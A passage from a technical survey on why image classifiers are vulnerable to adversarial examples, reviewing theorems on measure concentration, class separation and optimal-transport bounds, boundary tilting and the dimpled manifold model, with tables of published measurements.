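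They also examined whether high dimension by itself makes classifiers vulnerable. Their test case was "big MNIST", in which every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels. They prove that if every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at a distance ε, every classifier of the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable at a distance bε, and vice versa. The proof converts classifiers of the original digits into classifiers of the enlarged ones, and the reverse. Enlarging a picture stretches any change by a factor of b, and averaging the blocks of an enlarged picture shrinks any change by at least that factor. The attacker's limit per pixel is therefore the same at every size, even though the number of dimensions grows as b².

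Adversarially trained networks followed this rule. The change needed to fool them was about twice as large at 56 by 56 pixels as at 28 by 28, and it doubled again at 112 by 112. Ordinary networks instead became much easier to fool as the digits got larger, so their extra weakness came from training, not from the data.

Dimension also does not explain why networks are easier to fool on photographs than on digits. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 pictures (3,136 and 3,072), and both datasets have ten classes, yet networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to U_c, which should be lower for photographs because they vary in more ways. This fits Guth and colleagues' finding that simple pictures have higher densities. But Shafahi and colleagues did not measure U_c, and the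 datasets also differ in other relevant ways, such as how far apart their classes are.

### Smooth generators

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the problem of density by assuming instead that images come from a generator whose input is k independent Gaussian numbers. The images can then lie on a surface with no volume, as long as the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, smooth means that the generator's steepness is at most L, as in the theorem of Tanielian and colleagues.

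Any classifier of the pictures also divides up the generator's inputs, and the Gaussian inequality applies there. If no class has more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures that have a differently labelled one within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If the pictures are scaled so that their average length matches that of the random inputs, about √k, then with L = 1 a change of 2L is 20% of the average picture's length when k = 100, but only 2% when k = 10,000. The guarantee covers changes that lead to other pictures from the generator, so these adversarial examples are on the data manifold.

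Allowing changes off the manifold need not make a classifier much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest picture that the generator can make, it withstands arbitrary changes at least half as large as the realistic ones it withstood before. PixelDefend uses a similar idea, but the proof assumes an exact search for the nearest picture. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that accurate classifiers share many adversarial examples. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the pictures, the guaranteed fraction of pictures for which a single change can fool both is only 2δ lower than for one classifier.

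To compare the bound with trained networks, they used a GAN with k = 100 and estimated its smoothness from samples. The table shows the change needed to fool the most vulnerable quarter of images, as a percentage of the average length of an image. "Realistic" changes are those that turn an image into another image from the generator.

| Dataset and classifier | Error rate | Upper bound for any classifier | Measured, realistic changes | Measured, any change |
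|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Unlike the cube theorem with measured densities, this bound is informative about images, but it doesn't explain how fragile the networks are. On CIFAR-10, the bound is about 500 times the change that fools the ordinary Wide ResNet and 50 times the change that fools the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap may exist because the bound is loose, since Fawzi and colleagues consider their estimate of smoothness conservative. When they instead measured changes in the generator's input, where the bound doesn't depend on smoothness, it was only about two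 and a half to six times the change the networks withstood.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues holds for any way of labelling pictures, including a person's. They infer that if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional. With 100 inputs to the generator, the bound is large enough to be consistent with human robustness, but more complex datasets may need many more inputs. A realistic model would then have to be non-smooth, for example by using a separate function for each class. This fits the experiments of Brown and colleagues, in which one generator per class often did better than a single generator. The argument depends on how one measures human robustness, because the theorem limits the length of a change and not how visible it is.

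Uneven density is a reason to doubt that a generator could be equally smooth everywhere. Suppose an invertible generator has one input per pixel. Nearly all its Gaussian inputs have the same density per dimension, so to reproduce the density range that Guth and colleagues found, it would have to stretch the space around some pictures about 2,750 times as much per dimension as around others. This is consistent with the theorem, which depends only on the greatest stretching, but it makes a single value of L a poor description of most pictures.

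### Measuring the premise on real images

Researchers can test measure concentration directly by looking for a set of images that grows slowly when they add every image within an attacker's reach. Suppose, for illustration, that the average brightness of photographs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a classifier is wrong only on the darkest 5%. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can darken a picture by at most 0.31 standard deviations, which raises the share of errors from 5% to 9.2%. One such set is enough to show that an error rate of 5% does not force most images to be vulnerable at this budget, because the theorems would guarantee that only if every set of that size grew quickly.

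Three studies by Mahloujifar, Zhang, Evans and others, published between 2019 and 2022, estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10. One of them searched among half-spaces, such as the set of all images below a certain brightness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object that these studies used only small images and didn't compare the same pictures at different resolutions, so they can't show what happens as the number of dimensions grows.

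Their own study does vary the number of dimensions while keeping the content the same, by shrinking high-resolution colour pictures to several sizes. The pictures come from three collections: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 kinds of dish; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made a picture.

To estimate the volume of a class, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and multiplied the box's side lengths. A class that fits into a volume V must have a density of at least 1/V somewhere, which gives a lower bound on U_c. The table shows their averages over classes, converted to dB/dim.

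| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.5 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| ResynthDB | 5.6 | 8.8 | 11.7 |

These figures come from a much cruder method than the diffusion-based one Guth and colleagues used, but at 64 by 64 pixels they are only a few dB/dim lower. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put the cruder figures into the cube theorem and found that the guaranteed probability was below zero at the size of real attacks. At 64 by 64, the theorem would need root-mean-square changes of 0.70 to 0.80 of the full range.

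The rise with resolution is less certain than the failure of the theorem. At 96 by 96, a picture has 27,648 dimensions, and most classes had only a few hundred photographs. The researchers therefore flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered each photograph to make at least 30,000 pictures per class. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. With so few samples per dimension, the box comes out too narrow in the directions that vary least. For independent Gaussian samples, this would add less than 2 dB/dim at the largest size, while the measured rises were 6 to 9. But altered copies of the same photograph are not independent, so the effect could be larger.

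They then attacked 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences, at resolutions of up to 400 by 400. The next table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The change per value is a root mean square on the 0-to-1 scale, and the total change is a Euclidean length. Both are calculated from the reported mean squared changes.

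| Dataset | Per value, 64 × 64 | Per value, 400 × 400 | Total, 64 × 64 | Total, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

Larger pictures needed smaller changes per value, so vulnerability grew with dimension even though the data became denser. The measured total change grew between 1.3 and 2.6 times. It would have stayed constant if the cube theorem described these networks and U_c stayed fixed, and it would have grown 6.25 times if the rule for enlarged digits described them, since the change per value would then stay the same.

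Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes the loss of robustness. But the block-averaging argument of Shafahi and colleagues suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. A classifier could average each 4-by-4 block of a 256-by-256 picture and pass the result to the best 64-by-64 network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this combination on VegSeed should take a change of about 0.026 per value, apart from small differences in how the pictures were shrunk. The best network trained on 256-by-256 pictures withstood only 0.0086. The combination would be about three times as robust, but it would lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures because networks for small pictures are usually less accurate.

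## When data confined to small regions allow a robust classifier

Photographs are too dense for the cube theorem to guarantee adversarial examples, but that doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, look for properties of the data that would guarantee that one exists.

### How small the classes must be

In their definition, a distribution in n dimensions is localised if some region holds at least 1 − δ of the probability and has a volume of at most

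C · e^(−nε)

where C is a constant. (Their own word is "concentrated".) The attacker's budget ε is an L2 distance, on a scale where the space of all inputs is a ball of radius 1.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier requires localised data. If an attacker can make a classifier mislabel at most a share δ of inputs, then at least one class is localised. If all K classes are equally common, then every class is localised, with Kδ in place of δ.

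To see why, let A be the region that the classifier labels "cat". A picture of a cat is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in A. The safe pictures therefore lie in the part of A left after trimming a layer of thickness ε from its surface. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which is related to the isoperimetric inequalities, implies that this part has at most (1 − ε)^n times the volume of A. For ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, this factor is about 10^−141.

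The exponential shrinkage does not depend on the existence of a robust classifier. The proof also assumes that all the data lie at least ε from the edge of the ball, and this alone confines them to a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has (1 − ε)^n times the original volume. The classifier only reduces the constant C from the volume of the whole ball to the volume of A.

Without this assumption, a robust classifier can exist even when each class is confined to a small region, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In a cube with sides of length 2, one class fills a slab around the plane where the first coordinate is zero, and the other fills a slab around the plane where the second is zero. If the slabs are 0.001 thick, each takes up one two-thousandth of the cube in any number of dimensions. Yet a simple classifier has a robust error of at most about 2% at ε = 0.01, all of it from where the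 slabs cross.

### Photographs against the volume condition

The theorem's budget refers to a ball of radius 1, so we converted it ourselves to compare it with photographs. For greyscale pictures of 4,096 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 moves a picture a distance of 2.0 in the unit cube. The trimming argument then limits the safe pictures of a class to a volume of about 10^(−0.06d), or 10^−247. The average density that Guth and colleagues measured corresponds to a volume of 10^(−1.14d), or 10^−4,670. The theorem concerns a region that holds nearly all the pictures, so a fairer figure is the volume that holds 95% of them, 10^−2,500, which is still over 2,200 powers of ten below the limit.

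Real photographs often contain pure black or white pixels, which puts them on the edge of the cube, where the proof's assumption fails. If the attacker also has to stay inside the cube, the condition is much weaker. In that case, if the classifier gives a class's label to at most half of the cube, the inequality behind the cube theorem requires only that the safe pictures of that class fill no more than about one four-millionth of the cube.

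Photographs thus meet the condition easily, but this doesn't show that a robust classifier exists, because the comparison ignores the labels. Labelling photographs at random would leave their volume unchanged but make an accurate classifier impossible. Even sensible labels can rule out a robust classifier. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and are zero in another 1,000, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The data have zero volume, but because of measure concentration, 99.7% of samples lie within a distance of 3 of the other class.

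Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much smaller a single class is than the whole dataset, using the same kind of box for both. At 64 by 64 pixels, the average class box was smaller by 2.0 dB/dim for vegetable seeds, 1.2 for food and 0.7 for the pictures from different image generators. Even 0.7 dB/dim is a factor of about 10^800 in volume. But a small box can lie entirely inside a larger one, so these figures don't show that the classes are apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that checking this is generally intractable for real image distributions.

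### Adding a gap between the classes

Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition. Each class must have a region that holds at least a fraction 1 − δ of its pictures, and at most a fraction γ of its pictures may lie within 2ε of other classes' regions. They prove that some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

The classifier labels a point "cat" if it is within ε of the cat region and not within ε of any other region. If a picture in the cat region is more than 2ε from every other region, any change of up to ε leaves it within ε of the cat region and more than ε from the others, so its label stays the same. The proof doesn't use the volume of the regions, and small volumes help only by leaving room for gaps between them.

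In general, a gap of ε isn't enough to guarantee a robust classifier, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better proof could reduce the required gap from 2ε to ε. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are 1.5ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so whatever label the classifier gives it will be wrong for one of them.

A classifier can be robust on a spread-out class even if only the other class is compact. In another of their examples, the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions. The compact class is centered on a point P, and its points' distances from P, measured along the surface, are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. A flat boundary between the classes leaves a share ε/0.1 of the compact class vulnerable to changes of size up to ε, so half of it is vulnerable at ε = 0.05. But the spread-out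 class is almost entirely safe until ε is close to a quarter of the way round the sphere, since nearly all its points are about that far from P.

These proofs don't provide a practical way to find the regions. Pal and colleagues build a working classifier only for a special case, in which each class lies near its own flat, low-dimensional subspace. The classifier approximates a new image by a weighted sum of a few selected training images and returns their most common label. Every input that leads to the same selection gets the same label, and these inputs form a polyhedron that can extend much farther in some directions than in others.

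With 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, this classifier was right about 97% of the time. The paper compared it with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image and guarantees the result up to a certain L2 distance. On images scaled to length 1, the accuracy that smoothing could guarantee fell below 10%, about what guessing would achieve, at a distance of about 0.06. Attacks inside the polyhedra pushed the smoothed network's measured accuracy below 10% at about 0.4. This second test favours the new classifier, because its answers can't change inside the polyhedra. For CIFAR-10, the paper applied the method to features computed by another network instead of to pixels, and left open whether small changes to the pixels could greatly alter those features.

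### Distances between differently labelled images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the L∞ distance. They repeated the measurement with random labels. The table shows the smallest distances. Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes.

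| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Real labels, training to training | Real labels, test to training | Random labels, training to training | Random labels, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

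With the real labels, every distance is more than twice the budget, once a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are left out. Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap allows a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. If all the classes are at least 2r apart, it computes

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i)/r

for each class i, and chooses the class with the smallest value. At an image of a cat, the value for "cat" is 0 and the values for all other classes are at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so "cat" still has the smallest. The function is also smooth in the sense that it never changes faster than 1/r per unit of distance. For the CIFAR-10 images, this would allow a budget of 0.106, or 27 brightness steps instead of the usual eight.

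Ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images and reached robust accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Because of that access, the results show only that the design of the network isn't the obstacle for these particular images.

### Why separated samples prove little

The theorem requires a gap between the classes across all the images that could occur, but a dataset contains only a few of them. Suppose that two classes are both spread evenly over the cube in 3,072 dimensions. Their distributions are identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing. But two random images are within 0.063 of each other in the L∞ norm only if all 3,072 of their values are that close. This has a probability of about 10^−2,800, so the classes would appear perfectly separated in any dataset anyone could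 collect.

The random labels show that this is a practical problem. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, even randomly labelled images are more than twice the budget apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for those labels on those images too, though it would have learned nothing that applies to new images. Passing the test at the usual budget is therefore not evidence of real structure. Yang and colleagues point out that the smallest distances are larger with the real labels, and that difference is evidence of some real structure.

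The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image with a different label is less encouraging. It is 0.479 with real labels and 0.475 with random ones. With random labels, about nine in ten training images have a different label, so the second figure is close to the average distance to the nearest training image, whatever its label. A typical test image is therefore not much closer to its own class than to the others, at least in this norm.

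Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They argue that close images of different classes must be rare, because none appear in the test sets. This doesn't follow, because close pairs can be absent from every sample even if every image has a close neighbour from the other class, as in the example of the cube.

Human vision is better evidence of a gap. Pal and colleagues argue that a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to make a person see a cat. If people give an image the same label after nearly all changes within the allowed size, then human vision is a robust classifier, so at least one exists. Its robustness need not be perfect, and some attacked images do fool people.

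### The smallest error any classifier can have

When classes do come close, it is possible to calculate how much error this forces on every classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from the pair of a cat and a dog no more than 2ε apart. An attacker can change both into the same picture, so any classifier fails on at least one. For two equally common classes, they prove that

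smallest possible robust error = M/2

where M is the largest share of each class that one can match with the other class in such pairs, using each image only once. If 400 of 2,000 cats can be matched with 400 of 2,000 dogs, no classifier can have a robust error below 10%. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the cheapest way to match one distribution with another. Here a pair costs nothing if the attacker can confuse its members, and 1 otherwise.

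In the example with 1,000 Gaussian dimensions and 1,000 empty ones, we can match each sample with its mirror image in the other class. At a budget of 3, this pairs 99.7% of each class, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 49.8%, even though the data have zero volume.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the bound for classes 3 and 7 of three datasets (cats and horses in CIFAR-10), with 2,000 training images per class. They concentrated on the L2 norm because the classes were so well separated under the L∞ norm that the bounds were of little interest. Forcing the error up to 50% took a much larger L2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure the cats and horses are the best separated of the three pairs. Yet adversarial training stopped converging on them beyond a budget of 1.5, compared with 3.8 for MNIST and 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST. Even at smaller budgets,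 the trained networks had higher error than the bound.

Pal and colleagues object that these bounds describe the sampled images, not the distribution they came from. The calculated minimum tends to be too low, because a classifier chosen to suit one sample can do better on that sample than the best classifier for the whole distribution does on average. A large minimum is therefore still cause for concern, but a minimum of zero may mean only that the sample is small.

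*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* also uses optimal transport to find the lowest error achievable under attack. Its formulas suggest a different training method, which is to modify the data adversarially in advance and then train on them as usual.

### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

Whether the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust depends on the data and the attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues analyze two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. If the Gaussians are spherical and the attacker's perturbations are bounded in L2 norm, the same flat boundary is best for every bound, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is as robust as any classifier can be.

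An attacker with an L∞ budget can change every coordinate at once, which makes features with small differences between the classes useless. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in every coordinate. The first coordinate has a mean of ±2, depending on the class, and 900 others have means of ±0.1. The Bayes-optimal classifier combines all 901 and has an error of 0.016%. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.2 can swap the two classes' means in the 900 weak coordinates, which raises the error to 93%. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an error of 2.3% without an attack. The same attacker can raise it only to 3.6%, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve under this attack.

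*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that accuracy and robustness conflict for a similar distribution, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this distribution overlap, while those in image datasets are separated. They also note that the proof requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the two means of a weak feature. They are right that the conflict isn't universal, but their evidence that it doesn't apply to photographs is that the samples are separated.

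If the classes are separated, more than one classifier is Bayes-optimal. Ordinary error depends only on the labels of images that occur, so a classifier can label the gaps in any way and remain optimal. Some of these classifiers are robust, while others make errors right next to the data. Yang and colleagues credit several earlier studies, including one by Richardson and Weiss, with showing that Bayes-optimal classifiers aren't robust in general.

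### Possible but hard to learn

Uneven density can allow a robust classifier to exist even when a trained network does not learn it. Gilmer and colleagues used two concentric spheres as their classes. The spheres have zero volume and are 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier exists that withstands any change smaller than 0.15. A network trained on 50 million points from the spheres still misclassified some points on them.

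Robust learning can also require more data. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the smallest error any learning method can achieve on two spherical Gaussian classes when it has to estimate their means from examples. Suppose the data have 3,072 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and each coordinate of μ is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. After one training example, the best method has an ordinary error below 0.1%, but an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.1 raises it to about 28%. With ten examples, the error under attack falls to about one in a million. A robust classifier exists for these classes, but one example doesn't contain enough information to find it. Xiong and colleagues report in their survey that robust models generally need more training samples than accurate ones, and that the number grows with the dimension of the data.

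More data may not be enough if finding a robust classifier is too hard computationally. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn that, for some tasks, no efficient algorithm of a broad type can learn a robust classifier. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs is one of these tasks.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, robustness carried over poorly to new images. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. Another method, TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output near each training image, reached 48.6% on test images. Switching off random parts of the network during training, a standard remedy for overfitting, raised this to 52.3%. The same network design reached 99.99% when it was trained on the test images.

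## How trained classifiers fill the empty regions

Training changes a network only in response to its scores on the training images, so the decision boundary in empty regions depends largely on the network's initial weights and on what it learned nearer the data. If this part of the boundary runs close to real images, small changes to those images can push them across it, producing adversarial examples.

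### A boundary that tilts at no cost

Suppose that a picture has only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and that x₂ is always zero. Cats have x₁ = 1 and dogs have x₁ = −1. A linear classifier computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "cat" if s is positive. With a positive w₁ and w₂ = 0, the boundary is at a distance of 1 from every picture. With w₂ = 10w₁, the boundary runs almost parallel to the line of data, at a distance of

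w₁/√(w₁² + w₂²) ≈ 0.1

from each picture. An attacker can now turn a cat into a "dog" by lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.1. Yet the classifier is still 100% accurate, and its scores for real pictures are the same as before, because w₂ only ever multiplies zero.

Tanay and Griffin show that if the data do not vary in some direction, a flat boundary can tilt until it is arbitrarily close to them without changing any labels. They call this boundary tilting. If the data vary slightly in that direction, tilting changes few labels. In one of their examples, the variance along the second axis is a millionth of that along the first. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the pictures, but cuts the distance from the boundary to a typical picture by a factor of about six.

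With many unused directions, no single weight has to be large for the boundary to be close to a picture. If a picture has one useful value and 3,071 that are always zero, and all the weights are equal, the boundary is only 1/√3,072, or 0.018, away. An attacker who changes every value needs to change each one by only slightly more than 1/3,072.

Training may not produce a tilt even when a tilt wouldn't hurt the classifier's performance on the training pictures. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes w₂ in proportion to a weighted sum of the x₂ values in those pictures. This sum is zero, so w₂ keeps its starting value. A classifier that starts with w₂ = 0 never tilts, while one that starts with a random w₂ keeps the resulting tilt.

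Tanay and Griffin found a different cause of tilting in support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They trained several to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, varying the regularisation, which limits how far the boundary can adapt to individual training images. With strong regularisation, the weights pointed within about 4° of the line between the average 3 and the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83°, the training error was close to zero and the test error had risen. The extra weight went to directions in which the digits vary little, but never to those in which they don't vary at all, since those can't help to fit an unusual digit.

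Rescaling the data can make this much worse. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every direction to have equal variance, rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance dominated the classifier's weights. The classifier mislabelled only 1.5% of test digits, but the distance from a digit to its adversarial example was around 10^−18.

### Unused weights in two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument about starting weights to a small neural network. It computes

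N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

where each of the m terms is a neuron, which passes on its weighted sum of the pixel values if this is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The sign of N(x) gives the label. The data lie in a flat subspace of the d-dimensional image space, with ℓ directions unused. Training changes the wᵢ but not the uᵢ. As in the linear case, the parts of the wᵢ that point in unused directions keep their random starting values.

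These leftovers make the output sensitive to changes that no real picture contains. If k neurons are active at an image, the gradient of N in the unused directions almost certainly has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

With half the neurons active and nearly all directions unused, this is about 0.5. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a suitable change in the unused directions flips the label, and that the same direction works for many images. Its length is at most

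8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons that push towards the other label. If every pixel value is of order 1, an image has a length of about √d, while the network's output on the training images closest to the boundary grows much more slowly with d. In very high dimensions, the harmful change is therefore relatively tiny.

The second theorem guarantees little for images of realistic size. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, we calculate that this allows at most eight neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push towards the other label, the limit on the perturbation's length is about 45 times the output, while the diagonal of the whole cube is about 55 long. The first theorem, about the gradient, has no such restriction.

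The leftovers are also avoidable. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights make the network more robust in these directions, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Fitting the data doesn't push an unused weight back up, so shrinking it by 0.005% per step, for example, reduces it to 2% of its starting value after 78,000 steps.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that what remains of the starting weights would stop mattering if training ran to convergence. The weights would grow without limit, and their direction would approach a combination of the training images, which has no component in the unused directions. Haldar et al. concede that starting weights can matter in practice, where training stops early, but look for a cause that remains at convergence.

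Haldar and colleagues model the data as several clusters. Each cluster has a d-dimensional signal inside a D-dimensional space, plus its own small random shift, which can point in any of the D directions. The fully trained network classifies new images from the clusters correctly with high probability, but it also relies on the shifts. As D − d grows, a smaller change is enough to fool the network, and the required change per pixel tends to zero. The researchers infer that images with more pixels but no more useful detail should make a classifier more vulnerable.

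This result relies on empty directions in a slightly different way. All images in a cluster, including new ones, share the cluster's shift, so the shift is a real but weak clue to the label.

The prediction that classifiers become easier to fool at higher resolution holds only for some of them. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the total change that fooled a support vector machine on 99% of them grew from 4.6 to 31, almost in proportion to the width. The change per pixel therefore stayed nearly the same, despite about 39,000 extra dimensions. But the ordinary networks that Shafahi and colleagues tested did become easier to fool on enlarged digits.

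### Codimension and the space around the data

A defence could try to fill the space around the training images with correct labels, as adversarial training does. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that this takes far too many images when the codimension is high.

In one model, each class is a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within distance ε of the surface, and this tube has all d dimensions even if the surface has only two. Adversarial training covers only the balls of radius ε around the training images. If these balls are just large enough to cover the surface, they miss points that lie above the gaps between training images at a distance close to ε from the surface. When d is much larger than k, almost all the tube's volume is at distances close to ε.

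For a flat surface with training images on a regular grid, the balls cover at most a share

π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1)/Γ(d/2 + 1) · (√k/2)^k

of the tube, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For a two-dimensional surface, this is π/d, or 3% in 100 dimensions. For a 20-dimensional surface in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, we calculate a share of about 10^−20, even though every point of the surface itself is inside a ball.

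Some classifiers extrapolate well outside the balls. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is right throughout the tube if the images are dense enough, because the image nearest to a point above the surface is usually also the one nearest to the spot below it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two parallel planes 2 units apart. With 450 training points, the nearest-neighbour method withstood every attack they tried of length below 1. Adversarially trained networks did not, even with 6,498 points, and they became easier to fool as the number of empty dimensions increased.

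They also measured the direction of attacks on ordinary networks that had to distinguish two concentric circles. Most attacks pointed within 10° of the normal directions, which are at right angles to the circle. But in high codimension, most random directions do too. The last column of the table gives our own calculation for random directions.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
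|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

The attacks clearly favour the normal directions in codimensions 1 and 10. In codimension 500, they point along the circle more often than random directions would. Real images have a high codimension at coarse scales, so it is not surprising in itself that attacks on them are nearly perpendicular to the data.

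### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that the whole boundary runs alongside the images. If natural images lie on a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, then in their model the boundary between cats and dogs is almost parallel to the sheet, rather than cutting through it like a vertical wall. Shallow dimples take the boundary just below each cat and just above each dog, so that each image is on the correct side.

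They compare training to hammering a thin sheet of metal into shape. Each misclassified image pushes the nearby boundary up or down, and over many rounds the boundary comes to follow the image surface. The boundary needs only gentle bends to pass under one group of images and over another if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction. The steepness also lets a tiny vertical change to an image reverse its label. An adversarial cat would then be a "pseudo-dog" a short way below the surface, far from any real dog. The change would look like noise because it would be unrelated to what dogs look like.

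Tests on artificial images gave mixed results. Shamir and colleagues generated images of 3,072 values from 128 random numbers. They then divided the length of a step in the attacker's direction by the length of its part along the surface on which the images lie. A random direction would give a ratio of about 4.9. On two kinds of curved surface, the ratios were 33 and 18, so the attacks were much closer to perpendicular to the surface than a random direction would be. On a flat surface, the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed almost entirely within the surface.

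Melamed and colleagues later proved that, in the flat case, networks have large gradients perpendicular to the data. Their theorem sets a minimum for the perpendicular part of the gradient but no maximum for the part along the surface, so both results can hold. A ratio of 1.0001 means the score changed about 70 times as fast along the surface as away from it. Leftover weights may exist but contribute little to an attack.

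For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They measured how far an attack had to go if it could move only along this surface, and how much of an ordinary attack's effect remained after keeping only the part of the attack along the surface.

| Dataset | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for an attack | Effect of the part along the surface | Attack along the surface, relative to an ordinary one |
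|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.68 | 8% | 3.6 times as long |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% | 6.2 times as long |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% | 5.7 times as long |

Attacks were more perpendicular than random directions only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The last two columns of the table add little independent evidence. If the boundary near an image is roughly flat and the attack goes straight towards it, a ratio of R implies that the part of the attack along the surface has 1/R² of the effect, and that an attack confined to the surface must be R times as long. This predicts effects of 7%, 3% and 3%, close to those in the table, and the lengths fit about as well.

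The measurements support the weaker claim that most of what fools these networks lies outside the autoencoder's surface. They don't show that training aligned the boundary with that surface, because a randomly oriented boundary would give similar figures on photographs. The surface is also only an approximation. With 128 dimensions for CIFAR-10, it leaves out many of the small realistic changes that Guth and colleagues found around textured pictures, so a change that leaves the surface may still produce another natural image.

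### How much of the cube one label fills

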